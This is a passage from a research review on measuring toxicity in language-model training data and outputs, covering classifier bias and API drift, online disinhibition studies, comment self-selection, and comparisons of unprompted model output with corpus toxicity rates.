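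Agreement rates are a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare events. If 2% of a random sample is toxic, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reader 98% of the time. An agreement rate also combines missed toxicity with wrong flags, while the correction formula requires a separate rate for each.

In a larger test, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and made less toxic versions of it by filtering the training data, rejecting toxic samples, or steering the model as it generated text. Forty-nine raters judged 300 continuations for each version, with at least three raters for each text. The researchers included extra texts with high Perspective scores to have enough of them to study, then reweighted the results to compensate.

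For the original model, the share of texts that raters called toxic rose with the Perspective score. The methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the human ratings. But after the strongest interventions, raters found most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 harmless. The correction formula predicts this, because correct flags disappear as a model improves while false ones remain. Automatic scores therefore make a model that produces very little toxic text look more toxic than it is, and understate its improvement over its predecessor.

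The test also revealed errors specific to generated text. Researchers usually stop a continuation after 20 tokens, which can cut a word short. If the remaining part is "ass", the classifier may flag the text. Twenty tokens can also be too few to judge tone. Agreement between Perspective and the raters tended to rise when Welbl and colleagues used longer samples and removed unfinished sentences. Human text that ends at a full stop doesn't have this problem, so a matched comparison should cut both kinds of text in the same way.

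Human judgment is an uncertain standard too. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the instructions behind its training labels let annotators apply the label for either alone. Sensitivity and specificity always depend on who provides the reference judgments and what instructions they follow.

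### Dialect and identity terms

Classifier errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found a similar error in the scores for the model they had trained on the most strictly filtered data. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of that model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

Perspective also gave higher scores to African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many African Americans. Gehman and colleagues used a second classifier to estimate how likely each text was to be in this variety. The estimate correlated weakly with toxicity scores, at 0.16 for prompts, 0.21 for their human continuations, and 0.12 to 0.15 for unprompted text from three models. These correlations could reflect differences in content as well as bias.

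Welbl and colleagues had human ratings, so they could better separate real differences in toxicity from bias in the automatic scores. When they prompted their original model with tweets in African American English, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 72% by Perspective's scores, compared with 59% for tweets in the English associated with white Americans. Human raters judged 100 continuations from each group and found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, though the sample was small.

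This bias can barely affect the overall toxicity rate of a large corpus, because the corpora contain so little of the dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open corpora and found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, leaving aside a collection restricted to educational pages. If a classifier wrongly flagged all of the C4 documents containing the dialect, which make up 0.07% of that corpus, C4's toxicity rate would rise by only 0.07 percentage points.

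The rare-event problem also affects the dialect counts. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts the dialect classifier had picked out. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true share of dialect texts is therefore probably lower still.

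Filters tend to remove African American English more often than other text. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list removed 37% of the documents classified as African American English, but only about 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, especially when the latter came from song lyrics or social media posts.

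This kind of bias matters most when testing whether a model distorts the make-up of toxic text. If a classifier gives text a higher toxicity score for containing the word "gay", a model's hostility could appear to have shifted towards gay people when the model had only mentioned them more often. Similarly, a test that draws many of its prompts from African American English will tend to show a higher toxicity rate in the model's output than in the corpus as a whole, even if human readers see no difference.

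Other errors lower the measured rate. Hartmann and colleagues' review reports that classifiers can miss hate that depends on background knowledge rather than hostile words. It also cites an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, against 0.97 for the same insult in English. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found the opposite problem in German, where Perspective overestimated toxicity. A difference between two languages' measured toxicity rates may therefore reflect the classifier more than the speakers.

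### Scores that change over time

Perspective also changed between studies. The rescoring that nearly halved the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts took place in February 2023, about two and a half years after the collection's release (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The top score band shrank from 25,000 sentences to 5,228, and the bottom band grew from 25,000 to 48,600.

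Rescoring the same text even a few months later could change the results. The benchmark HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models' saved outputs. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method of reducing toxicity published only months before, from 0.332 to 0.236.

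The scores fell by different proportions, so old scores cannot be updated with a single conversion factor. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to other methods, and further training on non-toxic text looked better.

Rescoring only part of an experiment creates a new error. Many researchers scored their models' outputs with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Prompts that the newer version would have scored as harmless therefore stayed in the "toxic" group. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and outputs did.

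### What replaces Perspective

Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, so researchers will need another tool. Jigsaw considered requests for access only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with the move. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which gives researchers a fixed record for checking old results.

Hartmann and colleagues also reviewed the alternatives to Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns that it tends to treat swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone. *Dolma* describes a corpus filter that was also trained on Jigsaw's forum comments, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will outlast Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without a change of name,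 as Perspective's did. Users of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, write their own definition of harm in the prompt. This helps when the definition suits the question, but two studies using the same model may measure different things.

Some studies now use a chatbot as the judge. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective partly because its scores could change between versions. They instead used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, with a scoring rubric, to assess four models, including Claude Haiku itself. They report clear differences in toxicity between the three open models and Claude Haiku, the only closed one. Part of that difference could come from Claude Haiku scoring its own style more leniently. Claude Haiku also runs on its developer's servers, so its scores could change between versions too.

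Model judges also misjudge content, as in the inflated violence scores in *Toxicity of the Commons*. Agreement between two models does not show that either is accurate. For example, the filter HarmFormer's 81% detection rate is its true sensitivity only if GPT-4o's labels are correct.

Measured rates are also less reliable when developers use the same classifier to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it. Hostile text that the classifier misses stays in the corpus, and the classifier then misses the same kind of text in the model's output. A corpus filtered at a threshold of 0.5 also has a measured base rate of zero, so a single flagged output makes the amplification ratio infinite. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with fixed versions, and full disclosure of the prompts given to any model judge.

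### The highest score in 25 samples

Many of the best-known results are worst cases over 25 samples rather than rates. They are given as expected maximum toxicity or as toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic sample. Both measures are useful for safety testing because they describe how bad a model's output can get when someone samples it repeatedly, but neither can go directly into an amplification ratio.

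When there is no prompt, every sample comes from the same distribution, and the toxicity probability converts exactly to a rate. If each sample is toxic with probability r, the chance that all 25 are harmless is (1 − r)^25. The toxicity probability T is therefore

T = 1 − (1 − r)^25, so r = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/25)

Gehman and colleagues reported an unprompted toxicity probability of 33% for GPT-2, which is the chance that at least one of 25 samples is toxic. Since 1 − 0.984^25 ≈ 0.33, about 1.6% of GPT-2's individual samples were toxic.

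| Share of single samples that are toxic | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 4% | 64% |
| 8% | 88% |
| 16% | 99% |

Toxicity probability exaggerates low rates and understates the differences between high ones. A model that produces toxic text 16% of the time does so twice as often as one at 8%, but its toxicity probability is only an eighth higher.

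Repeated sampling also accumulates classifier errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a toxicity probability of 33%, the same as GPT-2's. Expected maximum toxicity has a similar weakness, because the highest of 25 scores is often the one the classifier overestimated most. The expected maximum cannot be converted to a rate without knowing how all the scores are distributed. It also rises with the number of samples, from 0.44 with 25 samples to 0.65 with 100 for unprompted GPT-2.

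The conversion fails when prompts differ in risk. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 48% for non-toxic prompts, which the formula converts to 2.6% per sample. That is correct only if every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that half the prompts never produce toxic text and the other half produce it 10% of the time. The toxicity probability is then 46%, which converts to 2.5%, but the true rate is 5%. In the most extreme case, 48% of prompts always produce toxic text, the rest never do, and the true rate is 48%.

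The formula gives the lowest rate consistent with the data. If a few prompts produce many of the toxic samples, the true rate is higher, because each prompt counts only once toward the toxicity probability. For non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's true rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 48%. For toxic prompts, where its toxicity probability was 88%, the range is 8% to 88%. HELM avoids this problem for its chosen prompts by also reporting the toxic fraction, the share of all generated texts that score as toxic.

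## Whose writing is over-represented in the training text?

People say far more than they write, but almost none of what they say ends up in a training corpus. A corpus consists of text that someone chose to write, a website's owners chose to publish and a developer chose to keep. Each choice favours some people over others, so a model that matched its corpus perfectly could still produce ruder or politer language than most people use in conversation.

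Online text could be more hostile than speech because the same people behave worse online than face to face, which psychologists call online disinhibition. Or hostile people could write more, or write where more people can read it. In the first case, forum text would misrepresent how nearly everyone talks. In the second, it would represent a few hostile people's speech fairly accurately but give them too much weight.

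### Swearing in speech and on the web

Web text does not contain much swearing. In OpenWebText, Elazar and colleagues counted 458 offensive words per million tokens, or about one in every 2,200. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is roughly one every quarter of an hour of continuous talk, which is less than many people swear among friends.

Transcribed speech can also score as more toxic than edited text. Trhlik and colleagues found this when they compared the speech and subtitles in the BabyLM corpus with Wikipedia articles and books. The comparison is imperfect because screenwriters wrote many of the subtitles and much of the real speech was addressed to children.

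Swearing is also a poor measure of toxicity, since friends who swear while watching football on television usually don't drive each other away. Web text could therefore contain less swearing than casual speech but more of the kind that drives people away. This would be hard to show with a classifier, because a transcript doesn't record tone of voice or whether the speakers are friends.

### Suler's account of online disinhibition

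The psychologist John Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, described how some people disclose more about themselves, or behave worse, online than they would in person. He called the kind and confiding behaviour benign disinhibition and the rude, angry or threatening behaviour toxic disinhibition. He proposed six causes, which can reinforce one another:

- Dissociative anonymity: other people don't know who the writer is, so the writer can keep online behaviour separate from the rest of life and feel less responsible for it.
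- Invisibility: even people who know each other's names can't see a frown or a bored look, which might have stopped them.
- Asynchronicity: a reply may take minutes or months, so the writer doesn't have to face an immediate reaction. Some people post something hostile and leave.
- Solipsistic introjection: readers give the other person an imagined voice and character. The exchange can then seem to take place inside their own heads, where people say things they would never say aloud.
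- Dissociative imagination: some people treat online life as a game with its own rules, which they leave behind when they turn off the computer.
- Minimised authority: dress, body language and surroundings no longer signal rank, so people worry less about disapproval from above.

Suler expected the effect to vary with personality, from a small change in some people to a dramatic one in others. He also rejected the idea that disinhibition reveals a "true self". In his view, someone who is calm in person and aggressive online has two real sides that appear in different settings. If he is right, forum posts show what people secretly think no better than polite conversation does.

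Suler argued from clinical theory and observation, and left it to later research to find out who is most prone to disinhibition and when. Several of his causes also apply to writing in general. A novelist, for example, can't see readers' faces and waits months for their reactions. Anonymity and the absence of authority distinguish forum posts from signed, edited articles more clearly, so the theory predicts more hostility in forums than in news. It also predicts more confessions and personal advice in forums than in ordinary conversation, which a toxicity score would not detect.

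### Testing anonymity and eye contact

Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, tested three possible causes separately. They randomly paired 142 students at two Israeli institutions and asked each pair to agree by online chat on a solution to a dilemma. The pairs were anonymous or identified, visible or invisible to each other, and with or without eye contact, making eight combinations.

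According to Scientific American, the partners sat in different rooms. Some shared identifying details, some saw side views of each other's bodies through webcams, and some had to keep near-constant eye contact through close-up cameras on top of their computers. The researchers measured flaming (hostile expressions such as insults, swearing and threats) using the participants' own reports, expert judges' ratings of the transcripts, and an analysis of the text.

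Lapidot-Lefler and Barak found a significant main effect only for eye contact (F = 3.02, p < 0.01), although they had expected anonymity to matter most. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. Anonymity made a significant difference only in combination with eye contact (F = 2.09, p < 0.05), and invisibility made none. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden. They rarely made threats while keeping eye contact, even when they were anonymous and only their eyes were on screen.

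The experiment had only about nine pairs in each of its eight conditions. Partners influence each other's tone, so the 142 students provide closer to 71 independent observations. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect of anonymity. Results from earlier experiments also conflict. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite one study in which anonymous internet users flamed more than people talking face to face, and another in which people who had disclosed their names or addresses flamed more than anonymous ones.

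All eight conditions used online chat, so the results can't show how much more hostile people are online than in person. Lack of eye contact might help explain a difference between writing and speech, but it can't explain why forums are more hostile than newspapers, because people almost always write without eye contact, whether they are posting on a forum or reporting the news.

The pair later used the same three factors to study kindness and self-disclosure in 144 adults, in *The benign online disinhibition effect*.

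### Are hostile people hostile offline too?

In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) tested the idea that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation and works poorly online. In eight studies with a total of 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark, they found little support for this idea. They concluded that people who seek status are drawn to politics and are equally hostile online and offline.

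In four of Bor and Petersen's surveys, people reported how often they had been hostile in political discussions over the past 30 days. The questions covered offensive remarks, threats, comments people later regretted and, in one survey, cursing. The table gives the average answers from the study's appendix, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day).

| Survey | People | Hostility offline | Hostility online | Correlation |
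|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 954 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| United States, second | 998 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| United States, third | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The surveys show almost no sign that the internet makes peaceful people hostile. If it did, many people would report hostility online but not offline, yet someone with an offline score of 0 had a predicted online score of between 0.003 and 0.028.

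People may have given matching answers to seem consistent. In the last two surveys, Bor and Petersen checked for this by randomising which set of questions came first and comparing only the answers people gave first. The online score was 0.048 lower than the offline score in one survey, and the difference was not significant in the other.

Respondents still rated online discussions as less pleasant than offline ones, and Bor and Petersen suggest this is partly because online hostility is more visible. In Denmark, respondents' average score for how often they saw a stranger being insulted was 0.17 offline and 0.38 online. The gap was smaller for insults against themselves, at 0.11 offline and 0.15 online. The American gaps were in the same direction but smaller, with scores of 0.28 offline and 0.34 online for strangers, and 0.20 and 0.22 for respondents themselves. Only a few people hear two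 strangers quarrel in a bar, but thousands can read a quarrel under a news article, and a web crawler can collect it.

Peaceful people may also avoid political discussion online. Bor and Petersen estimated the chance that a discussion partner would score above the median for willingness to take risks in pursuit of status, a trait that was correlated with hostility. The chance was 52% offline and 59% online in the first American survey, and 56% and 62% in Denmark. In the third American survey, the figures were nearly equal, at 61% and 62%.

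Later research found the same link between online and offline hostility beyond these two countries. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that people who were hostile online were also hostile offline in every country. These studies rely on self-reports, but *The offline roots of online hostility* (Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen) found that Danish users' hostility on Twitter correlates with administrative records of their childhood and adult lives.

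Another weakness of the surveys is that they measure hostility per month, whereas a corpus consists of individual messages. In the first American survey, people reported discussing politics less online than offline (0.18 against 0.25 on the same kind of scale) but being hostile equally often, which suggests that a larger share of their online discussions was hostile. Dividing hostility by discussion gives 0.39 online and 0.28 offline. The Danish figures suggest the same, though more weakly, and in the third American survey the two ratios are nearly equal. The answer scales are too coarse for exact division, but the results are consistent with online political text being more hostile than political talk, even if nobody is hostile more often per month.

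The results are also consistent with disinhibition. A strong correlation means that the people who are most hostile offline are also the most hostile online, but removing eye contact could still make a given conversation worse, as it did in the chat experiment.

### A few accounts write much of the text

A corpus is weighted by comment rather than by person, so people who post a lot count for more. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, found that 3.1% of commenting accounts had posted at least one toxic comment, and that these 929,000 accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments. They averaged about 600 comments each over the study period, compared with about 39 for the other accounts.

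Part of this pattern is automatic, because someone who writes 600 comments has more chances to write a toxic one.

Among accounts that posted toxic comments, only 2.9% of comments were toxic, compared with 0.8% of all comments on Reddit. A developer who deleted everything these accounts wrote would lose a third of Reddit's comments to remove the less than 1% that are toxic. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an account posted and how toxic it was (r = 0.01). Heavy posters have a large effect on a corpus's opinions and style, but they don't necessarily make it more toxic.

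Toxic comments also cluster in particular forums, and some subreddits have both many abusive accounts and a lot of toxic text. But 55% of accounts took part in a thread where someone posted a toxic comment. A developer who collects whole threads will therefore get a lot of civil text posted alongside toxic comments, and a model trained on those threads learns from both.

The share of toxic accounts depends heavily on the score at which a comment counts as toxic. Kumar and colleagues counted only comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or more for severe toxicity. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data with lower thresholds.

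| Severe toxicity threshold | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

A small minority of accounts write the worst abuse, but a third have written at least one comment that scores 0.5 or more for toxicity, the threshold most corpus studies use. Some of these accounts are probably counted only because of classifier errors, since one wrongly flagged comment among hundreds is enough. Reddit's 0.8% rate of toxic comments isn't comparable with the rates in web corpora because it is based on a stricter threshold than 0.5, which would give a higher rate.

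Lee and colleagues asked 1,090 Americans to guess what share of accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was around 42%, but the actual figure was 3.1% at the 0.9 threshold. The respondents understood the definition. In one of the three studies, participants accurately sorted 20 real comments into severely toxic and other, then guessed that 45% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The guesses would have been only about eight percentage points too high at the 0.5 threshold, but participants had learned a different definition.

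Participants estimated volume much more accurately. In the first study, they guessed that accounts with toxic comments wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, close to the true 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see roughly the amount of toxic content they expect, but attribute it to far too many people. It is also hard to tell how many people wrote the text in a corpus, since a corpus seldom comes with that count.

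Online hostility is also older than today's social media, so developers can't avoid hostile text simply by collecting earlier posts. Avalle and colleagues compared comments from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and other platforms, including Usenet, a discussion system that began in 1980. PsyPost's headline about the study called toxicity a staple of online conversations.

### What the wider public would have written

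Measuring how far online comments differ from what most people would write requires comments from people who don't usually post them. For *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021), Kim, Guess and colleagues collected 6.5 million Facebook comments on 11,305 articles from 33 news outlets, posted over 11 days in October 2018. They also showed some of these articles to a representative sample of 2,200 Americans. Each person saw three articles and wrote a comment on each, even if they said they would not normally have commented.

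The average Perspective score was 0.330 for the real comments, 77% higher than the 0.186 for the survey comments. The gap remained when the researchers dropped comments of one or two words, so it didn't come from people typing "no comment" to finish the survey. These are average scores rather than shares of toxic comments, so the difference in toxicity rates could be larger or smaller.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to self-selection: the people who choose to comment are unusual. Habitual commenters were more interested in politics, more partisan and more polarised. But in the survey, daily Facebook commenters wrote comments that were only slightly more toxic than those of people who never commented there. Their survey comments were also generally less toxic than the real Facebook comments. The type of person who comments therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

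A better explanation may be that people choose when to comment. The difference in toxicity was larger between people who said they would comment on the particular post and people who said they wouldn't. Someone may scroll past twenty articles and reply only to the one that makes them furious. If so, Facebook would over-represent people's angry moments even if everyone commented equally often.

Other people's comments also affect how toxic a person's own comments are. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the two most-liked Facebook comments on an article before writing their own. When those comments were extremely toxic, with scores around 0.9, the average toxicity score of participants' comments rose from 0.21 to 0.33. Civil comments had no significant effect. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that hostility spreads within a thread.

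The survey setting could also explain some of the gap. Participants may have been more polite because they knew researchers would read their answers, but they may also have been less polite because their friends would not. Anonymity probably does not explain the hostility of the real comments, since Facebook asks people to use their own names.

Readers' votes add a further bias. Kim and colleagues found that likes increased with a comment's toxicity score up to about 0.53, then fell. The most popular comments were therefore insulting but not extreme, so a developer who kept only popular comments would select text close to the usual threshold for toxicity.

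### From the web into a corpus

Reddit users' votes helped to choose the pages in WebText and OpenWebText, but journalists, bloggers and other authors wrote them. OpenWebText also left out documents of 128 tokens or fewer, which would have excluded a page holding a single short comment. Gehman and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and argue that choosing text by its popularity there biases whose language and perspectives a model learns. This bias directly affects which subjects and sources are included, and affects tone indirectly, through links to hostile websites.

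Reader comments can also enter a corpus along with the articles they appear under. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this happens. They searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 72% of comments survived the step that extracts a page's plain text and discards menus and other clutter. Of the pages whose comments survived that step, 7.2% passed all the later filters. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that about 0.18% of crawled pages end up in the corpus with their comments.

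That figure looks tiny because filters discard most pages of every kind. The filters included rules about length and repetition, a test for English, and a quality classifier. When the researchers inserted test comments into saved pages, 29% of the pages passed the rules, 40% of those passed the English test, and 47% of those passed the quality classifier. A page in Polish fails the English test even if its comments are good.

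Showing whether filtering reduces the share of comments in a corpus would require the pass rate for pages without comments. If pages with and without comments passed at the same rate, comments would appear on about 2.4% of the pages in the finished corpus (72% of 3.4%). They would make up less than 2.4% of the text, because each page also contains an article. The true share could be higher, since a search for known comment systems misses websites that built their own.

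Quality filters affect whose writing is included more directly. Developers often train a classifier to separate text they consider good, such as reference articles and books, from ordinary web pages. The classifier favours writing that resembles edited prose, which mostly comes from people with the education, time or employment to produce it. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured mainstream white English. Filters based on toxicity scores can have a similar effect. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

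Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, so favoring edited prose doesn't guarantee a civil corpus. A corpus with a lot of recent fiction over-represents quarrels, even if the writers themselves are not quarrelsome.

### Forum-heavy and filtered corpora

The effect of selection depends on how much of a corpus is conversation. Longpre and colleagues estimate that this share ranged from 2% for the first LLaMA model to half for PaLM.

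Suppose that, compared with what the public as a whole would write on the same subjects, online comments are toxic twice as often and edited prose a quarter as often. A corpus of half comments and half edited prose would then be about 1.1 times as toxic as the public's writing. With only 2% comments, it would be about 0.3 times as toxic. The two kinds of selection would cancel out if comments made up 43% of the corpus. These multiples are hypothetical, though doubling is not far from the 77% gap in average scores on Facebook.

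A corpus dominated by news comments and political forums probably over-represents hostility, compared with what the public would write if everyone took part. This may not hold for forums on gardening or programming, because most of the evidence on who chooses to post concerns politics. A filtered corpus with little conversation or fiction probably under-represents hostility, because its text comes mainly from authors and editors who remove insults before publication.

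Comparing online writing with speech is harder. Researchers would need to record people's everyday conversations, collect the same people's posts, and have human readers judge both, since classifiers can mistake friendly swearing for abuse. Bor and Petersen compared people's own reports of political arguments rather than counts of hostile sentences. It also appears that no one has measured how much of the text in large web corpora comes from the most prolific writers. Developers usually store text page by page, without recording who wrote each comment, so the toxic text in a corpus like C4 could come from a few thousand prolific people or from millions who each wrote one toxic comment.

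## Do models write more toxic text than their corpus when given no prompt?

In the closest thing to a matched comparison, a large model wrote toxic text about half as often as such text appeared in its corpus. No measurement without prompts clearly shows that models amplify toxicity, but the samples and the corpora differ in ways that could hide some amplification.

Unprompted generation is the fairest test of pretraining because nobody chooses the context. Given only a start symbol, the model produces a mixture of news reports, stories and forum posts. If it had learned its corpus perfectly and sampled from its full distribution, it would write toxic text exactly as often as toxic text follows a start symbol in the corpus.

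Unprompted generation is also the setting least like ordinary use, in which people give a model a question to answer or a text to continue. Without a prompt, a base model writes something like a random page from its corpus.

### Gopher and its training text

Rae and colleagues trained six models on MassiveText. The largest, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. They drew 25,000 unprompted samples from each model and compared them with random passages from the training text. Both the samples and the passages were up to 100 tokens long, with any unfinished sentence at the end removed, and were scored for toxicity with Perspective.

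| Text | Mean score | Median score | 95th percentile | Share above 0.5 | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.296 | 0.8% | – |
| Gopher (280 billion parameters) | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.223 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.192 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.240 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 417 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% | 0.8 |
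| 117 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| 44 million | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.240 | 0.6% | 0.8 |

Rae and colleagues concluded that their models, when unprompted, do not amplify the toxicity of the training data. Both the median toxicity scores and the share of toxic text were lower in the models' output than in the training data, so the difference extends to ordinary text.

Gopher's ratio is imprecise because only about 100 of the 25,000 samples (0.4%) were toxic. Allowing for sampling error and rounding, it could be between about 0.3 and 0.7.

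Another table in the same paper implies a higher output rate. It gives Gopher a 15% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples, so about 0.65% of individual samples were toxic. If only 0.4% were toxic, that chance could not be much above 11%, so the two tables must differ in their samples or their scores. With the higher figures, the six models' ratios range from 0.7 to 1.1, which is close to mirroring the training text.

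The samples also came from nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which may discard hostile words. The comparison covers one family of models and one classifier.

Nucleus sampling could explain the low ratios, or the samples and the passages may not be the same kind of text. An imperfect fit to the corpus is an unlikely cause. Larger models predict text better, so if poor fit were the cause, their rates should be closer to the corpus rate than those of small models, but in the table they are further away.

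### What follows a start symbol

A random passage can come from anywhere in a document, while an unprompted sample resembles the text that follows a start symbol, which for most web pages and news articles is the top of the page. Hostile reader comments are usually further down.

Unprompted samples also differ from the corpus in their mix of sources. When Rae and colleagues prepared the training data, their software took up to about 30,000 bytes from each document it picked and put a start symbol in front. A book excerpt contains about 7,000 tokens, whereas web pages and news articles average fewer than 1,000. Books made up 27% of the training text, but these averages imply that book excerpts followed only about 4% of the start symbols. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would therefore write book text in about 4% of its unprompted samples.

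This matters because books and computer code had the highest toxicity scores in MassiveText. Suppose that 2.1% of book passages were toxic and 0.33% of all other passages. Then

corpus rate = 0.27 × 2.1% + 0.73 × 0.33% ≈ 0.8%

unprompted rate of a perfect model = 0.04 × 2.1% + 0.96 × 0.33% ≈ 0.4%

These rates match those measured for the training text and for Gopher, so the mix of sources could explain the whole gap even if Gopher mirrored its corpus exactly. My rates for books and other text are hypothetical, though, and other values would change the conclusion. In the extreme case where every toxic passage came from a book, a model that mirrored its corpus exactly would produce toxic text only 0.12% of the time, and Gopher's 0.4% would be more than a threefold amplification. A better baseline would be the toxicity rate of the first 100 tokens after each start symbol in the training data.

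### Models trained on other corpora

Document scores are a rough substitute for that baseline, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or a little over 100 tokens. The next table compares these scores with those of unprompted samples from models trained on three corpora. The output rates are calculated from each model's chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples.

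| Model | Corpus | Toxic documents | Sample length in tokens | At least one toxic in 25 | Output rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | WebText | 4.3% | 20 | 33% | 1.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | WebText | 4.3% | 20 | 45% | 2.4% | 0.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | WebText | 4.3% | 100 | 42% | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| C4 model, 1.4 billion | C4 | 0.6% | 20 | 16% | 0.70% | 1.2 |
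| C4 model, 1.4 billion | C4 | 0.6% | 100 | 12% | 0.51% | 0.9 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | MassiveText | 0.6% | 100 | 15% | 0.65% | 1.1 |

Gehman and colleagues made the 20-token measurements of GPT-2, and Welbl and colleagues made those of the C4 model. Rae and colleagues made the 100-token measurements, testing GPT-2 and their own C4 model alongside Gopher.

The models trained on C4 and MassiveText produce toxic text at close to the rate found in their corpora, while GPT-2 produces it at about half the rate found in WebText. The 100-token rows are more reliable, because a 20-token sample is shorter than a document's opening and so has fewer chances to include something toxic. A 501-character opening holds about six 20-token pieces. If an opening scored as toxic whenever any of its pieces did, and the pieces were independent, WebText's 4.3% would correspond to 0.7% of pieces. The smallest GPT-2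 would then produce toxic text more than twice as often as its corpus. The true correction for length is probably smaller, because hostile sentences tend to occur together.

Removing toxic documents from the training text made the model's output less toxic. Welbl and colleagues removed all documents with a toxicity score above 0.2 from C4, which left 85% of them, and trained a new model on the rest. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples fell from 16% to 9%. With a cutoff of 0.05, which left 22% of the documents, it fell to 4%, equivalent to about one toxic sample in 600. A cutoff of 0.1 gave 11%, so stricter filtering did not always lower the chance.

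The model trained on the most strictly filtered corpus still produced some text that Perspective scored as toxic, although no document in that corpus had scored close to 0.5. The model could have learned from abusive passages in documents with low overall scores, or Perspective could have wrongly flagged harmless fragments.

### Books, web pages and Wikipedia

Gehman and colleagues also drew 10,000 unprompted samples from each of five models and estimated the highest toxicity score to expect in sets of various sizes. The expected highest score passed 0.5 within 100 samples for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 samples for most of them.

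GPT-1, which was trained on novels, reached high toxicity scores soonest. GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL (a model trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia) had similar scores. A version of CTRL set to write in the style of Wikipedia had by far the lowest scores.

This order broadly follows the toxicity of the training text. The novels used to train GPT-1 had a higher toxicity rate than GPT-2's web pages, and Wikipedia was the least toxic part of MassiveText. GPT-3's corpus included an expanded version of GPT-2's. But CTRL's scores were about the same as GPT-2's, even though its web pages came from OpenWebText, which had half WebText's rate of toxic documents.

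The starting points also differed. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-1 a full stop to start from, so its samples resembled a later sentence in a novel rather than the first.

The two versions of CTRL are the same network, trained on documents that were each labeled with their source. The researchers started the samples with either the label for web links or the one for Wikipedia, so the difference in toxicity came from the label alone. Wikipedia text is less hostile than other web text, and CTRL reproduced that difference, as the theory of mirroring predicts. However, a source label is itself a small prompt.

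### Chinchilla

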